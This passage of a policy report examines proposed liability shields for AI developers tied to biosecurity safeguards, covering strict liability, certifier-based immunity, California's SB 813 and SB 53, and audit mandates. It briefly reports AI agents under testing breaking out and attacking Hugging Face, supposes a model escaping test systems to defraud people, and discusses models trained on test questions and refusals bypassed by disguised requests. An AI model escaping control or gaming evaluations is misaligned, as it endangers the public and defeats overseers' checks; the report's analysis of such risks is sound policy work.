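Some scholars want courts to go further and hold AI developers liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts already do this for dynamite blasting and other activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because its safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Judges and juries would then no longer have to use cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro is writing about cyberattacks and concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for physical harm, which a biological attack would cause.

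The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommends that Congress impose strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. A victim could also collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to divide the cost among themselves.

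If strict liability raised q from 0.3 to 0.8 in the worked example, a developer without a shield would pay up to $160 million a year for the first safeguard. It would therefore adopt that safeguard, which costs $100 million, without a reward. The value of immunity would also rise, from $150 million a year to $400 million. Strict liability would therefore make a shield less necessary as an incentive but more attractive to developers.

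Ramakrishnan objects that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold abilities that do more good than damage. Limiting strict liability to biological attacks would leave most uses of a model unaffected, but it would most discourage developers from offering the features that vaccine researchers need. The American Law Institute's web page on its AI liability project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes an article that raises a practical objection, arguing that wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance.

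Weil, who supports strict liability, accepts in a discussion under his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that liability may not deter a catastrophe unless smaller, more likely incidents come with it. There may be no such incidents before a biological attack. Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference, which could be the hardest part of their case.

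### How much is at stake?

If an attack killed 10,000 people and damages were $5 million per death, the total would be $50 billion, which is the most that the developer in the worked example could pay.

A developer is probably most likely to have to pay damages if it ran the model itself, flagged the attacker and did nothing. The risk should be much lower for a company that took every precaution its competitors took and was deceived, and lower still for an academic group whose free tool the attacker ran on a private computer. Careful developers therefore already have a fairly good defense, and a liability shield would remove less of their liability than the size of the damages suggests.

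But they can't be sure that the defense would work. When the American Law Institute announced its project in 2024, Mark Geistfeld, one of the scholars leading it, said that there was not yet enough case law to restate. There are many more lawsuits now, but they have resolved few of the legal questions. In April 2026, for instance, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a ChatGPT user who killed his mother and himself, but decided only that it could continue alongside a similar suit in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI was still asking the Florida court to dismiss the university shooting suits.

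For now, a developer has to plan for legal fees, the disclosure of internal documents and pressure to settle, even in cases it would probably win. If the Florida court accepts that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of facts, and higher courts agree, developers will have much less reason to want a liability shield. If the suits go to trial and the victims win, they may accept demanding conditions to get one.

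## How would a liability shield tied to safeguards work?

Under a liability shield tied to safeguards, a developer takes certain precautions, someone checks them, and in return the law makes the developer harder to sue. Proposals differ in how much protection they offer. The weakest let a developer show the jury a good audit report, while the strongest would prevent most victims from getting a jury trial.

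### From evidence to immunity

In the weakest form of shield, a developer that has passed an independent audit can use the results in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove everything that negligence law requires, and must also rebut the audit, perhaps by showing that the auditor tested an older version of the model or left out biology. The victim can also argue, as in the 1932 tugboat case, that the whole industry's standard was too low. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect that a favorable audit could help clear a company that had behaved responsibly. Developers can already get this protection without a new law.

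A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is usually stronger. The court assumes that a certified developer was careful until the victim brings evidence that it wasn't. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would add little if any credible evidence could overturn it. To make it matter more, a legislature would have to require unusually strong evidence to overturn it, or extend it to product liability, where a developer's care might otherwise not matter. The presumption concerns only care, so the victim would still have to show that the model made a difference to the attack.

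With a cap on damages, a victim still has to win a lawsuit in the ordinary way but can't collect more than the limit. If an attack killed 10,000 people and the average family would otherwise get $5 million, a $5 billion cap on the developer's total payment would reduce that average to at most $500,000.

Full immunity blocks a victim's claim unless the victim can show that the immunity doesn't apply, perhaps because the developer had lost its certificate or lied to get it. The victim must then still prove the rest of the case.

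The worked example shows how these differences could affect a developer's decisions. The developer was considering a safeguard costing $100 million a year, and then a further one costing $10 million. In the table, the first safeguard is assumed to be enough to earn the shield. The effects of each shield are guesses, chosen to show the pattern.

| Shield | What the developer faces after an attack | Most it would pay for the $100 million safeguard | What the $10 million safeguard is then worth to it |
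|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% chance of paying $50 billion | $60 million | $15 million |
| Audit as evidence | 25% chance of paying $50 billion | $75 million | $12.5 million |
| Strong presumption of care | 10% chance of paying $50 billion | $120 million | $5 million |
| Cap of $5 billion | 30% chance of paying $5 billion | $141 million | $1.5 million |
| Full immunity | Nothing | $150 million | Nothing |

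No shield in the table leads the developer to adopt both safeguards, and neither would a shield of intermediate strength. The $100 million safeguard is worth adopting only if the shield cuts the developer's expected payment after an attack from $15 billion to about $8.3 billion or less, but the $10 million safeguard is worth adopting only if that payment stays at $10 billion or more. The two ranges might overlap with other figures, but a shield that cut the payment further would still leave the developer with less reason to do more than the shield required.

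### Immunity for certified developers

Ball's proposal of April 2025 is close to the strong end of the range. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers. The commission would include officials, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and other members appointed by Congress and the President. To get a license, a certifier would need technical and legal credibility and independence from industry. It would then publish its own safety and security standards.

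A developer that wanted protection would choose a certifier, which would audit it once a year. As long as the developer kept its certificate, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The commission would periodically audit the certifiers too, and decide whether to renew their licenses.

The commission would have little say over the standards, because Ball wants certifiers to experiment and would give it no broad power to make rules. He wants everyone involved to concentrate on physical injury and loss of property, which would include harm from a biological attack. But the plan doesn't require any particular biosecurity safeguard, so a government that wanted models to refuse DNA-related requests, or developers to secure model weights, would have to rely on certifiers to ask for these measures.

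The immunity doesn't protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. Victims could therefore still sue, but they would have to prove conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. A developer might well lose its immunity if it flagged an attacker and did nothing, but probably not if it chose a cheap classifier over a better one.

Developers would also remain liable for their own use of their models. If a model escaped from a company's test systems and began defrauding people, the victims could sue. Claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, would still be allowed. But a state probably could not recover the cost of an epidemic through a public nuisance claim, because public nuisance is a tort.

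Ball sometimes describes the protected harm as misuse by customers and sometimes as misuse "by others", which could include someone who steals a model's weights. This ambiguity matters a good deal for biosecurity because a certified developer would have less reason to guard the weights if the shield covered theft. A legislature would do well to exclude theft from the shield.

Ball defends the shield by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity networks. People cheated by a fraudster over the phone can't sue the phone company. He argues that without a shield, an AI developer could be liable for almost anything, because intelligence has so many foreseeable uses, and that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards for AI.

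The comparison is less convincing for biology. A phone company only carries the fraudster's words, whereas a model produces its own answer. A developer can also check for requests about a fairly small set of dangerous agents, which is easier than listening for fraud in every call. As Ball acknowledges, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their immunity came with duties that a voluntary certificate might not match.

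### Where the immunity might stop

Ball offers weaker versions. In one, immunity would cover only harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. In another, the presumption would replace immunity for every claim.

Unlike a cap, a threshold leaves the developer exposed to the largest losses. At $5 million a death, 100 deaths come to $500 million, so a developer would probably have no immunity in the kind of epidemic that biosecurity safeguards are supposed to prevent.

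For biosecurity, that may be the plan's most attractive feature. A company like OpenAI would still value immunity from suits over shootings and fraud, perhaps enough to accept biosecurity conditions. It would also have a reason to keep adding safeguards, because it could still face a ruinous lawsuit after an epidemic. The main difficulty is determining whether an outbreak crosses the threshold, especially while people are still dying. Ball notes that damages are hard to estimate without a trial and suggests that the law name a neutral party to estimate them.

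*Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay on his plan, argues that a threshold should be compulsory and much lower. It suggests about $48 million to $71 million, which is two or three times the median "nuclear" verdict (a jury award above $10 million). It also proposes requiring developers to carry insurance and certifiers to put up capital they could lose. The lower threshold would matter after a contained attack that killed a few dozen people, for which the higher one might leave the developer immune. Damage from a large epidemic would exceed either threshold.

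### A scheme that began as compulsory

Ball took much of his plan from Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments license several private regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve, but let the regulators choose the methods. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) had already set out this model. The regulators compete for customers on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, since each must show that it achieves the required outcomes to keep its license.

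In the published version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), governments require companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, so no reward for joining is needed. Ball's version is voluntary, so it offers companies protection from lawsuits as a reward for joining. Hadfield has since promoted a version with the same reward. *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, a page from Fathom, a nonprofit that backs the idea, describes her proposal as giving companies liability protection for compliance and identifies it with California's SB 813.

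Ball also relaxed the demand for measurable outcomes, so that certifiers could start work without them. He suggests that lawmakers add targets later, such as a limit on the number of harmful incidents, once there is more evidence about what goes wrong. Such a limit could work for fraud, which happens every day, but not for biological attacks. Even if the chance of an attack were 1% a year, a lax certifier would have about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. For biology, the government would have to judge certifiers by the quality of their tests.

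AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes all proposals of this kind and recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have their own money at stake when judging a developer's risks, unlike certifiers under Ball's plan.

### A shield for biology alone

Hopkins and colleagues proposed a narrower scheme in October 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, would write biosecurity standards after hearing from the public. The standards would cover the tests developers should run and the safeguards they should have. The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, part of NIST, would accredit private evaluators, who would certify developers that met the standards.

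CAISI already runs its own biological tests, but Hopkins and colleagues think it could not test many models without delaying their release. They also complain that it has not told companies what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. With a written standard, universities and start-ups would also know how much testing was expected of them.

The plan creates no immunity. Hopkins and colleagues expect courts to treat a certificate as strong evidence that a developer followed best practice, which they say would "effectively shield" it from tort claims. That seems too confident, because a jury could still decide that a careful developer would have done more, and a certified developer would still have to pay lawyers to argue the point.

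Still, a standard from NIST should carry more weight in court than one a trade association wrote for its own members. Kierans and colleagues presume that courts would consider the practices in NIST's existing guide to managing AI risk reasonable, because the institute has a reputation for impartiality and consulted widely. They also argue that many AI companies already appear to fall short of the guide, and may therefore be breaching their duty of care. An official biosecurity standard could therefore help victims as well as developers, because meeting it would make a company safer in court and ignoring it would increase the company's legal risk. Immunity for companies that volunteer doesn't increase the risk for those that stay out.

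The government could also begin without waiting for Congress, because the administration can direct CAISI and NIST to do the work. Hopkins and colleagues ask Congress only to override a narrow set of state AI laws on national security matters, including biosecurity.

The plan's drawback is its small reward. A biological certificate would not help OpenAI in the lawsuits it is facing, which concern shootings and suicides. A company that thought a biological attack unlikely, or a resulting lawsuit easy to win, would not spend $100 million a year to strengthen its legal defense. The plan would work best where the missing safeguards are cheap, or where a developer already has most of them and needs only a little encouragement to add the rest.

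### Passing a test, reporting a fault or repairing it

The proposals from Ball and from Hopkins and colleagues would reward developers for meeting a standard. In August 2026, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposed liability protection for developers that not only submit their models to testing but also deal with the risks it finds. The government would require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses.

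SecureBio is trying to fix a real problem. Some companies already let outsiders test their models, but the companies often decide what the testers may examine, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. SecureBio has an interest in the outcome, since it makes biological tests and would presumably get more work. Its proposal leaves open how strong the liability protection should be and who would decide whether a developer had done enough.

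*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes another arrangement, though only in its glossary. It defines a safe harbor using the example of schemes that offer a reduced penalty or immunity to an organization that finds its own violations through systematic audits, promptly reports them and corrects them, unless it acted in bad faith. The safe harbors the paper recommends are for auditors and safety researchers, who might otherwise fear a lawsuit from the company they criticize.

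They are much warier of shields for developers. They think one is most justified when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that best practice could not plausibly have prevented, and they warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in return for a shallow audit. A court that made no mistakes would not find a developer negligent in such a case of misuse anyway, so this narrow shield would do the public little harm, but it would also give the developer little beyond certainty and lower legal fees. Ball is one of the paper's many listed authors, although the paper notes that they don't necessarily endorse every claim.

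A reward for passing a test is the simplest kind to run, but it encourages developers to look for tests they will pass. It also does not reduce the fear of lawsuits, which can discourage developers from looking for dangers. A reward for disclosure would reduce that fear, but reporting a fault does not make it less dangerous, so disclosure alone should earn only a small reward.

Tying the shield to repairing a model's weaknesses is closest to what the public wants, but repair is harder to judge. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 disguised requests that get past a model's refusals. The developer could train the model to refuse those 20 without fixing the underlying weakness, and the evaluator would have to test new requests to find out. If no repair worked, the developer would have to limit access to the model or withhold it, and might decide that the shield wasn't worth that.

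Combining disclosure with repair, as the schemes in the glossary do, seems the most promising approach. If the reward is only a smaller fine, it also leaves victims better off than the other proposals, because they keep their right to sue. But a fine can be reduced only if there is a rule to break, so this reward depends on a mandate. Victims' lawyers could also still use the developer's reports against the developer, unless the law kept those reports out of court.

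### Can a biological test carry this weight?

Most of these plans depend on tests of a model's biological ability, which are not very good at measuring danger. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a court couldn't use a high score on a written test to determine how much a model would have helped an attacker. SecureBio combines several tests into one index of biological ability, but it expects danger to increase along a spectrum, with no clear threshold. A reader commenting on its essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real lab.

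An error in a test of a model's abilities does more harm if the test grants immunity than if it triggers safeguards. If a developer could earn immunity by showing that its model was too weak to be dangerous, and the test was wrong, the public would lose both the safeguards and the right to sue. If a high score only obliged the developer to add safeguards, a mistaken high score would waste some money and inconvenience some scientists. Tests of ability are probably good enough to decide which models need safeguards, but they are a poor basis for immunity.

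A low score can also be misleading. SecureBio reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have added refusals. Anyone who gets around the refusals or steals the weights may still be able to use the underlying ability. An auditor can therefore test a version with minimal safeguards to learn what the model can do, and the released version to learn what the public can get from it. Brundage and colleagues list access to both versions among the kinds an auditor might need.

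A standard can certify safeguards as well as abilities, which is a good reply to the objection about laboratory evidence. Testing whether a model refuses a question requires no laboratory work. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether a model declines dangerous requests even when they are disguised, and whether it answers harmless questions that scientists need to ask. The standards that Hopkins and colleagues want would cover safeguards too. Certifying safeguards suits negligence law, under which a court considers whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Uncertainty about uplift would matter only later in the case, when the victim had to prove that the model had made a difference.

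But safeguards are hard to test well. Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own computers. If the experts get in easily, the defenses are weak, but if they fail, a more determined attacker might still succeed. A developer could also train its model on the test questions, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at or keep the questions without the auditor's consent. In biology, the questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish, which would make it hard for victims' lawyers to check the test that the developer was relying on.

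A certificate can also go out of date quickly. If a developer loosens a filter the week after an audit, or connects the model to new tools, people are no longer using the product that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A liability shield could follow the same rule and cover only the product the auditor examined.

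Refusals also don't protect against the theft of a model's weights, which is a reason to certify companies, as Ball proposes, and not only individual models. A certificate for refusals would mean very little for an open-weight model. Ball suggests that open models and biological models might each have their own certifiers, which could ask for better-suited measures, such as filtered training data.

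The strength of a shield should also depend on how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lightest usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one system. The next takes months and draws on internal records and staff interviews. Both can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. The two higher levels are meant to catch deception, but were not yet feasible in January 2026.

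An audit lasting a few weeks seems adequate as evidence, and a longer one might justify a presumption that victims can rebut, but neither is a sound basis for immunity. Ball's exception for deceitful developers helps less than it seems to, because victims would have to uncover a deception that auditors with far better access to the company had missed.

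## What have lawmakers done with proposals for AI liability shields?

California seriously considered protecting certified AI developers from lawsuits. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that the nonprofit Fathom sponsored, would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had been careful. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, only a short clause about evidence had replaced the presumption. Meanwhile, California, Illinois and some members of Congress became more interested in compulsory audits, which don't require rewarding developers for taking part.

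### SB 813 as a shield

Under the May 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, which could have certified developers' models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, as long as the model was certified at the time of the injury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of that version calls this "a shield against liability".

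The presumption was a weak shield compared with the immunity Ball had proposed a month earlier. A victim could have overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. It would therefore have mattered mainly against victims with hardly any evidence, who would probably have lost anyway.

The timing rule was also a poor fit for biological attacks, because the presumption depended on whether the model was certified when people were harmed. If an attacker used a certified model in January, the certificate lapsed in March, and people fell ill in June, the developer would get no presumption. But if the model was uncertified in January and certified by June, the developer would get one. For biological attacks, it would make more sense to base the presumption on whether the model was certified when the attacker used it.

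This early version did cover biosecurity, since it required each certifier to have a plan for dealing with specific high-impact risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The attorney general could reject a weak plan but could not rewrite it. The bill did not require certified developers to have any particular safeguard, so certifiers would have decided whether a classifier was good enough or how well a company had to guard its model weights.

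A certifier could lose its approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm. That gave certifiers a reason to take biological risks seriously, though perhaps not a strong one, since even a lax certifier could expect to go many years without an attack.

The Appropriations Committee warned that the presumption might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complex. A rule that favors defendants seems unlikely to encourage people to sue, but the two sides would also have been able to argue about whether the certificate was valid and covered the model version the attacker had used.

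### How the presumption disappeared

The bill changed several times over the next sixteen months.

| Version | Who would approve the auditors | What an audit or certificate would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes reasonable care until the victim brings contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No presumption |
| June 2026 | A new state commission, which would also write safety standards | No presumption |
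| July 2026 amendments | The same commission | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, with no commission | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses didn't explain why in its analysis that month, but it listed opponents from both business and advocacy groups. They included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people.

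The attorneys had the clearest interest in removing the presumption. If the removal was meant to win them over, it failed, because they still opposed the bill in January.

Without the presumption, developers had much less reason to seek certification. A certificate might still have reassured customers or impressed a jury, but the state no longer offered anything in return for one. Fathom still described the bill as aligning business incentives with safety, and compared it to private standards for accounting and green buildings. TechNet, which opposed the bill, was right to complain that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

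The June version gave the commission the bigger job of writing both a minimum standard, for companies that merely complied with state law, and an advanced standard, for companies that went well beyond it. Certified auditors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would check companies against the advanced standard. The text no longer mentioned biological threats.

In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the current clause, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The committee listed the clause among several changes made in response to feedback but didn't name who had asked for it. It did name Encode, an advocacy group, as the source of another request, which was for the legislature to choose some of the commission's members. McNerney agreed to let the legislature choose two.

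The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to write standards for fields as different as health care, finance and scientific research. TechNet warned that companies could face conflicting standards, pointing to a proposal for verification organizations in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

The industry won most of this argument. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both sets of standards, and made explicit that no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. In a letter the next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, accepted the final one 37 to 0.

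### What an audit is now worth in court

Section 8898.4(b) of the signed law covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by how an AI system was built, changed or used. In these cases, an audit carried out by an auditor using a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

The clause gives developers little new, since they could already try to show a jury a good audit report. A legal guide on Mondaq finds the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. At most, the clause probably spares the developer an argument over whether the jury should hear about the audit.

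The clause could even help a victim, because it concerns the fact that an audit took place, regardless of the result. If an auditor found that a developer's classifier missed half of the disguised requests for help with a dangerous virus, and the developer did nothing, the victim's lawyers would want the jury to know. A developer that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to have an audit, which the law allows.

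No developer can use the clause yet. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and originally gave the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set up the scheme. It requires working groups to help identify standards, but the Business Software Alliance pointed out that the law doesn't explain who makes the final choice or how a court should tell whether a standard applies. That criticism is fair, because a company deciding whether to pay for an audit of its biological safeguards should be able to find out in advance whether the audit will count.

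The Alliance's other complaint is less persuasive. It feared that companies would feel pressure to get audits to defend themselves, making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice, but an incentive is supposed to create some pressure. The Alliance asked lawmakers to specify that not having an audit could not by itself establish negligence. They did not, although the law provides that failing to follow one of its standards does not create liability on its own.

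A victim can therefore still argue that a careful developer would have had its biological safeguards audited. This argument will grow stronger if audits become common, just as Kierans and colleagues think industry standards already affect what courts expect. For biosecurity, the law's most useful effect may be to increase the legal risk for developers that avoid audits, which the original presumption would not have done directly.

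### Biology and the earlier California law

SB 813's auditors may have to examine biological safeguards, even though the bill does not mention biology, because an earlier law, SB 53, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

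According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The potential incident must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 813 defines an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 would therefore have to examine how the company carries out its promises on biological misuse.

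But each company writes its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company had installed the classifier it promised, and still have no legal standard for deciding whether the classifier was good enough. A company could also reduce its risk of failing by promising less.

SB 53's penalties are too small to change the decision in the worked example. A developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about it, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the example, even a fine that was sure to be imposed would have to exceed $40 million a year to persuade the developer to adopt the $100 million safeguard. The law probably relies more on embarrassment than on fines.

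SB 53 contains two small protections for developers. One is a safe harbor for reporting. Developers normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the state's Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document has reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal standards, and the state will treat it as complying with the state's rules.

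This saves the developer from reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. It does not affect a lawsuit by someone who caught a disease. It may not apply to anything yet, because no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) noted in September.

The second protection is that only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), private citizens, except some whistleblowers, can't sue a company for breaking its duties under SB 53. A victim of an attack can still sue for negligence, which is the more important route to court, and use the company's broken promises as evidence.

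### Rules for auditors

Lawmakers had tried for years to make AI companies hire independent auditors. An early version of SB 53 would have required such audits from 2030. *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, reports that lawmakers dropped the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns. Bills on chatbots for children and on AI in health care lost their audit requirements in the same way.

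The industry argued, among other things, that nobody had set rules for the auditors. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the auditing business "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have proper credentials and face consequences for misconduct. Their concern was reasonable, since an audit by an unqualified firm could give a false impression of safety.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed together with SB 813, partly addresses this. The law, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take an assignment that would compromise their objectivity. They must report any faults, how to fix them and what the audit did not cover, and keep their records for at least ten years.

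After a biological attack, victims could use those records to find out what the auditor had told the company about its safeguards, and when. The ten-year rule makes it more likely that the records will still exist, although a court would have to decide whether victims could see them.

These auditors must register, but designation as an IVO is optional and is meant to show greater expertise. The Government Operations Agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, so a developer that hired an IVO couldn't claim that California had approved its model.

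### From voluntary audits to compulsory ones

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which sped up their deadlines and asked for tougher proposals. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even before the attack, about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, according to a spring survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026).

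The order requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 and finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's guide gives both dates for the registry, probably because of an error in one passage that swaps the two deadlines.

The order also asked state officials and outside experts to consider four changes to the law by November 16. These would require frontier developers to accept auditors inside their laboratories, submit their safety documents to independent checks, build an emergency shutoff for their models, and report a wider range of incidents. Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

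The experts' recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set mandatory minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Newsom presented the 85-page plan in Washington as a template for federal law.

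One of the four outside experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier promoted a version of SB 813 that rewarded companies with liability protection. The new recommendations are closer to the compulsory scheme that she and Jack Clark originally proposed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main ones, which include licenses for auditors and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, but not a liability shield.

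A state willing to require audits has no reason to offer protection from lawsuits in return for them. The companies' own position makes a reward even less necessary. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said he was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation.

The recommendations are not yet law. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns. His promise, as quoted by CalMatters, does not include compulsory audits, so developers may face only voluntary ones for some time.

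Illinois went further in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor had indicated that he would sign it. By September, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) was listing Illinois among the states with laws similar to SB 53, which suggests that he did.

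The Illinois bill requires companies to give auditors access to everything they reasonably need, and auditors must report any significant failure to comply with the law. The company publishes only a summary of the report, but the state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full version. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the California committee's description of it mentions no protection from lawsuits. Illinois lawmakers therefore seem to have won both companies' support for compulsory audits without offering a liability shield.

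Audits are easier for developers to accept than expensive safeguards, though. Like SB 53, the Illinois law lets each company write its own safety framework, and the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law. A developer might support that and still resist a rule requiring it to spend $100 million a year on biological classifiers. The law is good evidence that developers will accept audits without a reward, but weaker evidence that they would accept any safeguard a government might choose.

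In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would also have auditors judge safeguards. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The verifier would assess whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company had dealt properly with the risks it found. The center could refer problems to the US attorney general.

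The California committee's summary of the draft mentions no liability shield. The draft would use the same kind of verifier as SB 813, but for enforcement rather than as a condition for a benefit. In October 2026, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing proposals in Congress as unlikely to advance soon. It also noted that some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage risks carefully.

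### How strong are the shields that became law?

Neither of the California laws gives a developer immunity, a cap on damages or a presumption that it was careful. SB 813 lets a developer use audit evidence that it could probably have used anyway. SB 53's safe harbor covers only incident reports, and its ban on most private suits applies only to duties created by SB 53.

In the worked example, suppose SB 813's clause reduced the chance that a court would make an audited developer pay from 30% to 29%. The developer would then spend up to $63 million a year on the first safeguard, rather than $60 million. The extra $3 million might be enough to pay for an audit, but it wouldn't persuade the developer to adopt a safeguard that costs $100 million. Full immunity would persuade it, but at a much greater cost to victims.

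Efforts to make developers easier to sue have struggled as well. In June 2025, Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticized an earlier expert report for Newsom for giving liability no substantial attention, and predicted that bills on the subject would stall. The courts have therefore had to work out most of the law. In the week that the new recommendations appeared, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

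Even a strong California shield might not have protected a developer from lawsuits in other states. An epidemic would spread across state lines, and victims elsewhere could try to sue under their own states' laws, which might not give a developer with a California certificate a presumption of care. Only Congress could offer a shield that worked throughout the country, so a developer worried about a $50 billion judgment would have good reason to wait for a federal offer before spending much to qualify for a state one.

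## What do liability shields in other industries show?

Congress has offered several industries nationwide protection from lawsuits, including through four programs that cover anti-terrorism products, emergency medicines, vaccines and nuclear power. The newest program is about 20 years old and the oldest almost 70, so there is a good record of who gets paid after an injury. There is much less evidence on whether a shield makes companies more careful, because Congress mainly wanted to keep useful products on the market.

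| Program | What the company gets | What it must do or have | Who checks | Who pays victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (2002) | A limit on liability after a terrorist attack, and sometimes a further defense | Government approval of its product or service, plus insurance | Department of Homeland Security | The seller's insurers, up to the limit |
| PREP Act (2005) | Immunity except for willful misconduct | A product that an emergency declaration covers | Health secretary and, for most products, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A federal fund |
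| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Injured people must go to a federal program before they can sue | A vaccine on the official list, and a tax on each dose | FDA and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | A fund that the tax pays for |
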